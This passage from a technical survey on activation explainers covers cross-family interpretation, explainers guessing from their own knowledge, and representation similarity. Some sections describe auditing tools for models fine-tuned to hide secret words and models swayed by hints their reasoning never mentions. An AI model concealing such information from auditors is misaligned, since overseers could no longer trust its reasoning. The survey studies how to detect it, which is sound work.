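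The explainer named the right country 72% of the time on the stereotyped version, twice as often as a Llama that received only the text. This is not good evidence that it can read the target's knowledge, because the explainer's accuracy fell to 3% on the shuffled version and to zero on the fantasy version. It also scored zero on the other five fantasy attributes. The target itself recalled the fantasy countries with 86% accuracy.

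When the explainer read activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, it gave the country that the target had learned in 3% of its answers and the stereotypical country in 94%. The explainer had evidently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country.

The test has some problems. A target that can recall a person's country when asked does not necessarily retrieve it on reading "My name is Mohammad Aziz", so the fact may be missing from the activations. In a follow-up with 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, the researchers trained a simple classifier on activations from layer 15. Its accuracy on new people was between 0.18 and 0.38, compared with about 0.10 for random guessing, so the activations seem to hold some of the information, but perhaps not much. The fantasy version is also very demanding, because the explainer would have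 to produce names it has never encountered. The shuffled version is fairer, since its answers are ordinary words. If the activations lack the information, an explainer would be justified in answering "I don't know", but not in naming the stereotypical country.

In the same follow-up, Li and colleagues trained the explainer on fantasy biographies too. Its accuracy over the six attributes averaged 0.24 when the target model had learned the biographies, and 0.27 when the activations came from an ordinary Llama that had never seen them. The score did not clearly depend on whether the target had learned the facts, so the explainer's own training probably accounts for most of it.

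In a further experiment, a small amount of information did come from the target. The target read a description of a person that ended with "Their name is", and the explainer had learned different facts about the same people. The explainer never produced the full name, but it produced part of it in up to 14% of cases when the activations came from the last layers. At those layers the target was about to write the first name, and a closely related explainer could detect this from the activations.

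Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also recovered some facts about invented people, perhaps because their training was more varied. The sceptical result therefore does not always hold, though the successes on this kind of question are still modest.

### When the explainer comes from another family

A different explainer makes the problem worse because its knowledge differs from the target's. A simple model shows how. Let $r$ be the share of questions on which the explainer really gets the target's answer from the activations. On the remaining questions it answers from its own knowledge, and this happens to agree with the target's answer a share $g$ of the time. The agreement between explainer and target is then

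$$\text{agreement} = r + (1-r)\,g$$

Suppose that $r$ is 0.2 for two explainers. A copy of the target might have $g = 0.9$, for an agreement of 0.92. An unrelated model with $g = 0.5$ reaches only 0.60, although it reads the activations equally well. Its extra errors come from facts that only one of the two models learned. A larger explainer may attribute knowledge to the target that the target lacks, and a smaller one may miss knowledge the target has.

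The copy's higher score is also less informative, because most of its agreement comes from shared training. Li and colleagues therefore prefer tests with unrelated explainers for finding out where an answer came from. They also note that if two explainers describe the same activation differently, it is unclear which description to believe.

The researchers tested an unrelated explainer themselves by training Ministral on Llama's activations, with the same settings they had used for Llama. Ministral's accuracy was 0.00 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for Llama, and 0.20 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.84. Over all six kinds of question, Ministral averaged 0.08 and Llama 0.64. The Llama scores are averages over 15 layers, while Ministral read only layer 15. This hardly affects the comparison, since Llama scored 0.78 on currencies and 0.83 on sports at that layer. Untrained patching did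 poorly with either explainer, averaging about 0.12 with Llama and 0.08 with Ministral, even though the researchers fitted an affine map between the two models.

Ministral scored 0.85 on currencies and 0.83 on sports when given the text, so it has the relevant facts. It must have failed to identify the passage's country or athlete from the activations. Its answers were still fluent. For a passage about paella and the Balearic Islands, it said that the dish came from Japan, and for one about a battalion in Vietnam, it described a new species of butterfly from Australia.

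One model family may still be able to explain another. Ministral gave reasonable answers to questions like those in its training data, such as how an assistant would express itself, but failed on a new type of question. Li and colleagues say that their training may have been inadequate and that they do not consider the task impossible. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* makes inadequate training a more likely explanation, since Qwen3-4B came within a few percent of Llama's own scores with a large adapter and far more data. The Ministral test does show that an explainer can completely misread an activation without any sign of trouble in its prose.

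### Activation Oracles on safety tasks

The same two problems appear in practical use. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers in the MATS mentoring programme tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models on questions a safety auditor might ask. Most tests used Qwen3-32B, with an oracle built from the same model.

Many of the answers were too vague to be wrong. The researchers questioned the oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning, and a judge model rated 49.4% of its responses as generic. A typical response was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. The more specific answers were often made up. While Qwen was working out how many ice cubes would remain in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was unsure about the number of fish in a pond.

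Three of the tests ruled out text inversion, because the answer was not in the text near the activations:

- Qwen received arithmetic problems to answer without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the result. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.
- A hint about the user's opinion changed Qwen's answer, and Qwen's reasoning never mentioned the hint. The oracle had to tell these cases from ones without a hint. It scored at best 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the activations scored 0.77, although the researchers tested it on its own training data, which probably flatters it.
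- Qwen produced the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", after a complete puzzle and after one that lacked a key fact. The oracle had to say whether information was missing. It gave the same verdict for both puzzles in 53 of 54 cases.

The last test has the same weakness as the one with invented people. The researchers report no classifier for it, so the activations at those neutral words may not have contained the answer.

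The researchers also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning. It did somewhat better here, with about 5% of its answers correct, specific and not obvious from the preceding text. They then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 cases but kept the words at the point of the question the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

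A test on censored topics showed that the oracle's own knowledge influenced its answers. Qwen avoids certain subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, although it has learned about them. The oracle detected the censorship in five of nine trials with activations and in seven of nine without them. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and its fine-tuning seems to have made it less likely to withhold them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every future evaluation include a run without activations as a standard check.

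The oracle did succeed on some tasks closer to its training. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations slightly towards a pirate concept, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before any change appeared in Qwen's text. It also identified the previous word in Qwen's reasoning much better than a model that received only the text at the point of the question. So oracles do get information from activations, but on harder questions they often rely on nearby words or guess.

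Better training has so far improved the usability of activation oracles more than their accuracy. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text written by the target model, improved the conversational data and supplied activations from more layers. They report that the oracles became substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable.

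Users can also estimate which answers to trust. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language*, asked four oracles to name secret words that other models had learned in fine-tuning. The oracles' stated confidence was useless. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was a much better guide, and when the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each one directly worked best. But neither method identifies the source of an answer. For example, an explainer that always guesses the stereotypical country would give the same answer in every sample.

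### Oracles with blind spots

Training can also make an explainer miss information that is present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without stating it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, expecting it to specialize in that copy.

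The results were the opposite of what this objection predicts. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the target's secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret from the target's and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret. When one target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy favoured "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" copy favoured "leaf".

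A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from activations in the oracle's late layers. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the oracle again gave the word a higher probability. A likely explanation is that the word leaves a trace in all of the target's activations but almost never helps with the training questions, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

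The experiment covers one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller for targets trained to refuse outright. Still, it complicates the case for matching the oracle to its target, because training an oracle on the exact variant under investigation may be worse than training it on the original model, the approach Karvonen and colleagues took.

### Evidence that the activation does matter

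The best reply to the sceptics from work on unrelated explainers is a set of controls in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. If the explainer answered from its own knowledge, it should do about as well without the right activation. The researchers tested this by removing or breaking one part of the system at a time:

- The ordinary explainer, with no adapter and no fine-tuning, did poorly, especially on questions about facts.
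- A randomly initialised adapter brought no improvement, so the extra input vectors do not help by themselves.
- An adapter trained only to reconstruct text brought a modest improvement.
- The fine-tuned explainer without activations improved considerably on classification questions but remained much weaker on facts and on the gist of a passage.

In another control, the researchers trained the system on activations paired with the wrong texts. The full system, trained on correct pairs, did best on facts and gist. An explainer's general knowledge can't account for this, because it offers no way to tell one passage from another. But the classification result supports part of the objection, because much of the score on questions about tone or topic comes from learning what typical answers look like.

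But the controls do not rule out text inversion. The questions are about the passages, so the answers are facts in the input. To answer that Bacqueville is in France, the explainer only needs to recover a word that Llama had read, without drawing on Llama's own knowledge of Bacqueville. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* therefore describes its answers as a readout of recoverable information, not an explanation of how the target works.

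The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, which answers questions from a reconstructed passage, has the same limit. It still aims to recover the input, so it does not test for anything the target model adds. On clinical summaries, however, it invented patient names far less often than explainers trained to answer questions directly.

Explainers matched to their targets provide evidence that explanations can contain information beyond the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses three variants of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. All three processed an identical prompt, and an explainer trained only on the original model described their activations. It named the variant's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the prompt. Because the prompt and the explainer were the same each time, the differences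 between the explanations must have come from the activations.

Such hit rates should be compared with false-alarm rates. In a similar experiment, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct variants trained on other words. An explainer that produces "book" this often will look successful whenever "book" is the right answer. Secret words may also be unusually easy to detect, because narrow fine-tuning can shift all of a model's activations in one direction, much as the pirate concept did. A fact that the target retrieves only briefly would leave a weaker signal in its activations.

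None of these studies combines the two strongest designs, a well-trained adapter between unrelated models and a target model with facts that the explainer has never seen. Li and colleagues suggest a version that needs no invented people, in which researchers collect questions that the two models answer differently and check whether the explainer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations. A classifier on the same activations would show whether they contain the answer.

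The objection is weaker for SAE features than for whole activations. A feature's direction does not come from any one passage, so there is no input text to recover. The simulator score is also based on comparing a description with the feature's real responses in the target, so an explainer that guesses will usually score badly. A description that scores well is useful even if the explainer guessed it.

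## How model family and scale affect activation similarity

A translator between two models is easier to train if the models arrange their activations in similar ways, because a simple map can then do most of the translation. Researchers disagree about how similar these arrangements are. Some expect all capable models to develop much the same internal structure, which would make mismatch less of a problem with each new generation. Some measurements of models from different families support this view, but others have found very little similarity.

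### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known case for convergence, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, so a vision model trained on photographs and a language model trained on text should come to resemble each other as both improve.

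The Platonic Representation Hypothesis mainly measures similarity by neighbour overlap, the extent to which two models place the same items close together. It compares 78 vision models on photographs of places and finds that models that did well on more of a standard set of tasks agreed more with each other than weaker models did. It also compares vision models given images from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

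One proposed reason for this is that a model with many tasks to perform has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs than a model with few. Another is that, if a best representation exists, large models have the capacity to find it, while small models may not and may settle for different approximations. By the capacity argument, large models from different families should become more alike. There is less reason to expect a small explainer to resemble a large target, since only the target would have room for the best representation.

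Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different inputs carry different information, so models trained on data from different senses need not become identical. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. For their main results, they compare vision models with each other and with language models, so these results are only indirect evidence about two language models.

### What remains after correcting for chance

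Part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, and both can raise the similarity score between unrelated models. Width raises CKA through the small-sample effect described earlier. With 1,024 inputs, the approximation for unrelated random matrices gives a CKA of 0.58 between a vision model with 1,024 dimensions and a language model with 2,048. If the language model has 8,192 dimensions, the CKA rises to 0.67. Greater depth raises the highest score over all pairs of layers.

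Greater width also exaggerates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues consider two models that share a fraction $\rho$ of their variance, with the rest unrelated. The true CKA is $\rho^2$, or 0.25 if half the variance is shared. But with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the activation vectors gain dimensions, even if $\rho$ is small.

Researchers repeated the comparison between language and vision models on 204 pairs and used shuffling to correct every score. For each measure, they then calculated how closely the similarity score follows the language model's ability.

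| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Correlation with ability, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that as language models improve, their activations more closely match those of vision models in which inputs are close neighbours. There is little evidence that the distances between inputs also match more closely. This includes distances between near neighbours, since a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is narrower because convergence in the full arrangement of inputs would imply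 convergence in neighbours, but not the reverse.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic, philosophical objection that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what an internal state represents, so researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a real representation of the world. This matters less for explaining features. An explainer has to recover what the target's vector responds to, and a correlation that both models learned from their data could be enough, even if it is spurious.

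Gröger and colleagues tested only pairs in which one model processes text and the other processes images or video. Two language models learn from much the same text, so they could well have more in common than these pairs do.

### Weak similarity between small models of different families

A small 2026 study directly compared six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from four families. Its author, who had been working in interpretability for about four weeks, ran 10,000 texts through each model and recorded residual stream activations at nine evenly spaced depths. This gives 81 pairs of layers for any two models, and the author scored the similarity of each pair with debiased CKA.

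| Models | Highest of 81 | Mean of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The scores between families are above chance, since none of 500 random shuffles matched them. They are also far below the score within Llama.

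However, the 0.914 comes from the first recorded layer of both Llama models, before they have done much processing. The two models share a tokenizer, and their vectors for individual tokens probably resemble each other from the start, so the mean of 0.605 is a fairer summary. More seriously, the two models are not independent. Meta made both by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B and then training the smaller networks to imitate the outputs of larger Llama models. Their similarity may therefore come from weights inherited from the same parent, which two separately trained models from one family would not have.

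The author also fitted linear maps between models and tested whether a simple classifier still worked after the translation. Accuracy at recognising sports news was about 97% after translation between the Llama models, compared with 98.6% for a classifier trained directly on the receiving model. Between Gemma and Qwen it was 71%, with chance at 50%. Accuracy was 64% for toxic text and near chance for positive or negative sentiment. A map fitted on the news texts themselves scored 50% on sports news, much worse than a map fitted on general text. One would expect the opposite, so the fitting may have been unstable.

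The hardest test was predicting the next token. Within the Llama family, the translated activations gave the right token 58.9% of the time, or 93% as often as a directly trained classifier (63.4%). From Gemma to Qwen, accuracy was 4.9% on the 500 most common shared tokens. The author estimated a ceiling of 10.3% from how often the two models' own predictions agreed.

The 10.3% ceiling is suspiciously low. The classifiers trained directly on Gemma and Qwen were right 66.8% and 75.3% of the time, so if they had been predicting the same tokens, they would have agreed at least 42% of the time. Their low agreement suggests that they often had different targets, probably because the two tokenizers split the text in different places. The map's 4.9% may therefore reflect the tokenizers more than the activations. If any of the top five guesses counts, the map reaches 18.0% against a ceiling of 20.2%.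 For predicting only the part of speech, translated activations achieved 65–80% of a direct classifier's accuracy.

The study was done by one newcomer and covers only one pair of models from the same family, and its maps cover only one pair of families. The author acknowledges these limits. The weak similarity between families is worth taking seriously because the study uses debiased CKA, but it probably overstates the contrast with Llama.

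### Emotions, common nouns and web texts

Some of the same small models appear very similar in Jeong (2026), *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, which compared how twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters arrange 21 emotion categories, including neutral. Jeong ran each model on short passages about someone who was afraid, grateful, calm and so on. Jeong averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all 21, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions. Jeong then used rank correlation to compare the resulting 210 values per model across models.

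In five of the six families, the correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B correlated at 0.81, even though they behave very differently when a user pushes back or gives them a procedure to follow. The highest correlation, about 0.92, was between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the 3B model was derived from the 8B model. In the sixth family, the base version of Gemma-3-1B correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Its activations nearly all point in the same direction, and Jeong considers comparisons with it unreliable.

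The high correlations depend heavily on the procedure. Jeong derived emotion vectors from text that a model read and from text that it wrote, and the two sets had a correlation of only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors derived from different models by the same procedure can therefore be much more similar than vectors derived from one model by different procedures. Some of the similarity between models is presumably due to their all reading the same passages.

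A larger study by Schiekiera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The study used eight instruction-tuned models from seven developers, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers calculated the similarities between 5,000 common English nouns in each model and correlated them with the average of the other seven models. The mean correlation was 0.74. It was about 0.80 when every noun appeared in the same fixed prompt and 0.57 when they averaged each noun's activations over 50 natural sentences. Each model also shared about half of each noun's five nearest neighbours with the group average, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

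An average of seven models is less noisy than any single model, so these numbers overstate how similar two models are. If every pair of models had the same correlation $r$, the correlation of one model with the average of $m$ others would be

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}}$$

With $m = 7$, a correlation of 0.74 with the average corresponds to about 0.60 between two models, and 0.57 corresponds to about 0.40. These estimates are rough because the group average also mixes all the layers of the other models, but they still indicate considerable sharing.

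In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) tested more models and used less selective material. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, took the activation at the last token of each text, and listed each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama, however, shared none.

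This was only an illustration, but in every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths had more similar activations than layers at different relative depths. The activations apparently go through much the same sequence of arrangements in each model, spread over however many layers it has.

However, the shared neighbours can reflect trivial properties of the text. Many of the texts that the earlier layers grouped together ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters, early and late layers in different models again shared neighbours, because they grouped strings by their last few characters. The researchers could find no such simple explanation for the neighbours in layers 30 and 40.

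### Token vectors and sparse autoencoder features

Similarity also appears before any layer has run. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers studied the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens and those it uses at the end to turn an activation into token probabilities. For 20,000 tokens, they calculated the cosine between every pair of vectors within each model, then correlated these cosines between models. Most correlations were high, even though the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. For most tokens, nearly the same weighted mixture of ten neighbours would also reconstruct the token's vector in either model.

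There were two exceptions. The Gemma 2 models resembled each other much less, and in the larger Llama 3 models, which use separate vectors for input and output, only the output vectors matched across models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B are both in this group, so even two closely related models can differ at the input, where another model's vector enters the explainer in the experiments on privileged access. The output vectors seem to be a better guide to the layers in between, since Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models using a map fitted to the output vectors.

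For explaining features, the most relevant comparison is between the features themselves. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, took SAEs trained on two models and matched each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They tested whether the matched features had similar geometric relations within their own models. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close in the other. In the middle layers of several pairs of models, similarity was high and well above that of randomly matched features.

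The selection of features makes this result look stronger than it is. Lan and colleagues removed matches that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only those whose features shared at least one keyword among their five strongest tokens. They say the first filter raised the scores significantly. The result shows that clearly matched features are arranged similarly in the two models, but not what share of a target's features have a match. A missing match is also hard to interpret, because two SAEs can learn partly different features even from the same model. The main comparisons are between closely related models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, because matching by token requires a shared tokenizer.

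### Why the results differ

The CKA study and the emotion study report different similarities between families, about 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, mainly because the researchers measured different things. Model size can't explain the gap, since both studies include Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Jeong's rank correlation uses only the order of the 210 values. Like neighbour overlap, it stays the same if one model stretches long distances more than another, whereas CKA falls. Two models can therefore have a low CKA and a high score on either of the other measures without either result being wrong.

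The measure is only part of the explanation. Schiekiera and colleagues correlated the actual cosines, without converting them to ranks, and still found strong agreement between models. However, their texts were much more uniform. When prompts repeat the same question with only one noun changed, that noun accounts for nearly all the variation. In ordinary web text, the topic, style, language and formatting all vary at once, and models may weight these differently. The fall from 0.80 with fixed prompts to 0.57 with natural sentences fits this explanation.

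Agreement between models probably also depends on the kind of concept. Any competent language model has to distinguish fear from gratitude, and common nouns are among the words models learn best, but many SAE features are far more obscure. Models could therefore agree closely on emotions and still agree poorly on a feature that responds to a rare piece of code or to one sense of an unusual word. None of these studies measures how agreement varies with a feature's rarity, which would be the most useful information for choosing an explainer.

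The choice of layers affects the average similarity more than the peak. Only nine of the 81 layer pairs in the CKA study compare the same relative depth. Wolfram and Schein's results suggest that most of the other 72 should score lower, so the mean of 0.05 between families is a poor measure of similarity between well-matched layers. The highest score is a better guide, but it was still only about 0.2. Jeong used one layer per model, the one where the emotions were most distinct. This choice avoids layers that hardly represent emotions, but does not directly favour agreement with other models.

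On balance, different model families seem to group common concepts in fairly similar ways, but the overall geometry of their activations on ordinary text seems much less similar. A linear projection would have to account for this difference in geometry, which is one reason to expect better results from the larger nonlinear adapters used in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

### What makes a family alike

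Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, an architecture and much of their training data, and sometimes share weights. Any of these could explain a high similarity score within a family, so useful comparisons change as few of them as possible.

Instruction tuning is the easiest factor to isolate, because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. In five families, Jeong found a correlation of at least 0.92 between the two versions, and 0.985 for Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues found that the token vectors in Llama 3 barely changed. Gemma-3-1B is again the exception, since tuning substantially rearranged its emotion vectors. Similarity also depends on the type of text. Wolfram and Schein found that Gemma-2-9B and its tuned version matched well at every depth on web text, but diverged in the later layers on instructions. An explainer built from one version could therefore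 have more trouble with the other version's late-layer activations when that version is following an instruction.

Width and depth are harder to separate, because developers normally increase them together. Judging by the token vectors, differences in width alone don't seem to prevent similarity. Depth changes which layers correspond. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers matched almost one to one, but the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral-7B. Across their models, the first 15 to 20 layers generally matched almost one to one. Pairing layers by relative depth alone may therefore produce poor matches near the start of a large model.

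None of the comparisons here isolates the effect of initialisation, which would require training the same model twice from different random starting weights. The closest is the feature study's pair of small Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, which learned from the same data with the same tokenizer but started from separate random weights. Their matched features were still arranged alike, so models can have some similarity without inheriting weights. The comparisons between Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 can't separate the effect of inherited weights from that of belonging to the same family.

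Models do not seem to need the same architecture to have similar activations either. Falcon Mamba, one of Wolfram and Schein's 24 models, is not a transformer and carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Its layers still matched those of the other models best at similar depths. The transformer design therefore cannot be the only source of this match in depth, though a common architecture may still make the activations more similar.

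Training data plausibly affects activation similarity, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from those of other factors. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They gave each model 32 tokens from its own training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. They then disabled one attention head at a time, replacing its output with the average of the other heads in the layer, to find which heads the models needed to reproduce the memorised passages.

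The layers that held the important heads were similar within a family and different between families. Models in the Pythia family had an average similarity close to 0.9. Three generations of OLMo models were also similar to each other, although their developers had changed the training data between generations. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, was the least similar to the rest. Chen, Han and Miyao attribute the pattern to each family's whole training recipe. StarCoder's result looks like an effect of data, but the model also differs from the others in other ways. Their measure compares where in the network memorisation takes place, so two models that use different layers could score as dissimilar even if they represent the passages in similar ways.

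The tokenizer is the hardest cause to isolate because it usually changes along with the model family, and it affects the measurement as well as the model. Wolfram and Schein avoided token-by-token comparisons by using one activation per text, and Schiekiera and colleagues did so by using one vector per word. Both studies found more agreement between families than the CKA study did, but they also differ from it in several other ways. A clean test would compare two models trained on the same data with the same architecture but different tokenizers.

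### Whether larger models grow more alike

The CKA study contains one direct comparison across sizes. The highest similarity score between Llama and Pythia was 0.208 at around 1 billion parameters and 0.181 at around 3 billion, while the mean hardly changed. The models show no sign of becoming more similar at the larger size, but the range of sizes is too small for a real test.

Several studies include larger models but do not establish whether models become more similar as they grow. Schiekiera and colleagues found substantial agreement between models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they did not run smaller models on the same nouns. Wolfram and Schein studied models with up to 70 billion parameters and showed that corresponding layers match at every size, but they did not test whether the similarity scores rise with size. In the memorisation study, families remained distinct up to 32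 billion parameters, which does not support the idea that large models lose their family differences.

Convergence between language and vision models also doesn't guarantee convergence between language models. If two language models each share 60% of their nearest neighbours with the same vision model, they must share at least 20% with each other. If each shares less than half with the vision model, they might have no neighbours in common, although that would be odd for two models trained on similar text.

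Similarity is also harder to measure reliably in small models. Jeong found that activations tend to point in one direction less as model size increases (correlation −0.88). Where this tendency is extreme, as in Gemma-3-1B, similarity scores become unreliable. If scores rise with size, better measurement could therefore be part of the reason. A convincing test would compare several sizes from each of several families on the same texts, correct for width and for the search over layers, and report distances as well as neighbours.

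Even if large models converge, a small explainer model might not benefit. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with video models and found that neighbour overlap rose with the language model's ability only for the two largest video models. For the smaller video models, overlap stayed low however capable the language model was.

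## Whether weak alignment is what makes explanations worse

Qwen and Llama arrange their activations differently, which may be why Qwen describes Llama's features less well than Llama does. But the two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and knowledge, and any of these could affect the descriptions. Activation alignment is weak when Llama's vectors, as Qwen receives them, don't match Qwen's own vectors for the same text. If this mismatch is the cause, a better translator should remove most of Qwen's disadvantage, but if the cause lies elsewhere, much of the disadvantage would remain even with a perfect translator.

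### Four explainers and a near-perfect correlation

Li and colleagues propose that activation similarity predicts how well an explainer will do. They measured how similar four explainers are to Llama-3.1-8B, using both SAE feature responses and the dot product. The table lists the explainers' average similarities, in percent, beside their scores.

| Explainer | SAE-pattern similarity | Dot-product similarity | Held-out features (judge) | Whole activations (simulator) |
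|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7 | 96.6 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6 | 85.3 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (fitted projection) | 54.3 | 21.5 | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The 70B model does better here than in the main comparison because its projection no longer starts from random values. Across the four explainers, SAE-pattern similarity correlates at 0.99 with the score on whole activations and at least as strongly with the judge score.

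But four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated measures would rank them identically about 4% of the time. A more serious problem is that cruder properties track the scores almost as well. Whether an explainer needs a projection (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't) has a correlation of −0.91 with the scores on whole activations. Whether it is a Llama model, as three of the four are, has a correlation of 0.85.

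Qwen's value isn't very informative either. Dot products miss rotated structure, so any two separately trained models should have a value near zero, even if they have much in common. Unlike the 70B model, Qwen had no fitted projection to raise its value. But Qwen's projection was trained with the rest of the explainer during fine-tuning, and Qwen ended up only six points behind the target on held-out features. It could hardly have done that if the vectors it received had remained as unfamiliar as a value of 0.1% suggests.

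SAE-pattern similarity also varies widely between features, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points for the instruction-tuned Llama and 14.6 for the 70B model. The same data could therefore support a better test of whether weak similarity harms descriptions. If it does, the 70B model should do worst on the features that match least, after allowing for how well the self-explainer does on each one. That comparison would have 1,550 points, all from one explainer, whereas the published plots have four for each test, one per explainer.

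### Fitting the projection beforehand

Li and colleagues came closest to manipulating alignment directly when they trained the 70B explainer in two versions. In one, the projection started from random values. In the other, they first fitted it on ordinary web text to minimise

$$\lVert h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}\rVert_2$$

which is the distance between the explainer's activation and the projected activation of the target. The last column shows how much of the gap to the self-explainer the fitted start closed.

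| Test | Random start | Fitted start | Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features (judge) | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 83% |
| Whole activations (simulator) | 12.6 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 57% |
| Activation differences (simulator) | 12.2 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 42% |

This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the explainer and the labels are the same in both versions. The gains are large, but on whole activations the 70B model still does worse than an untrained copy of the target.

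Li and colleagues treat the two versions as stand-ins for maximal and minimal alignment, but the fitted version's similarity values show that its alignment is some way from maximal. They say they matched activations from the same layer in both models. Taken literally, this pairs the last layer of the 32-layer target with a layer only 40% of the way through the 80-layer explainer. A better pairing might have closed more of the gap.

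Alternatively, a better starting point may only make training easier. Under LoRA, the random matrix had little chance to improve. With full fine-tuning and enough labels, it might have reached the same result as the better starting point. Alignment would then affect how much training the explainer needs, but not how good it can become.

The two versions also learned from different data. The version with the fitted projection had already learned from whole activations from FineWeb, the same collection of web text used in the whole-activation test. The version with the random projection had learned only from single features. This could be why the gain was greatest on whole activations, where the score rose 2.7-fold.

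A badly scrambled input harms explanations, but it is unclear whether alignment still matters once a projection has been thoroughly trained. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* suggests that it may not matter much. Its adapter was not required to match the explainer's own activations during training, yet Qwen still came within a few percent of Llama.

### Predicting the effect of a changed activation

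Li and colleagues trained explainers on two further tasks in which the vector matters less, and the target's advantage over other explainers persists. One task uses activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state and see whether its output changes:

$$\mathcal{M}\big(x;\ h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big)$$

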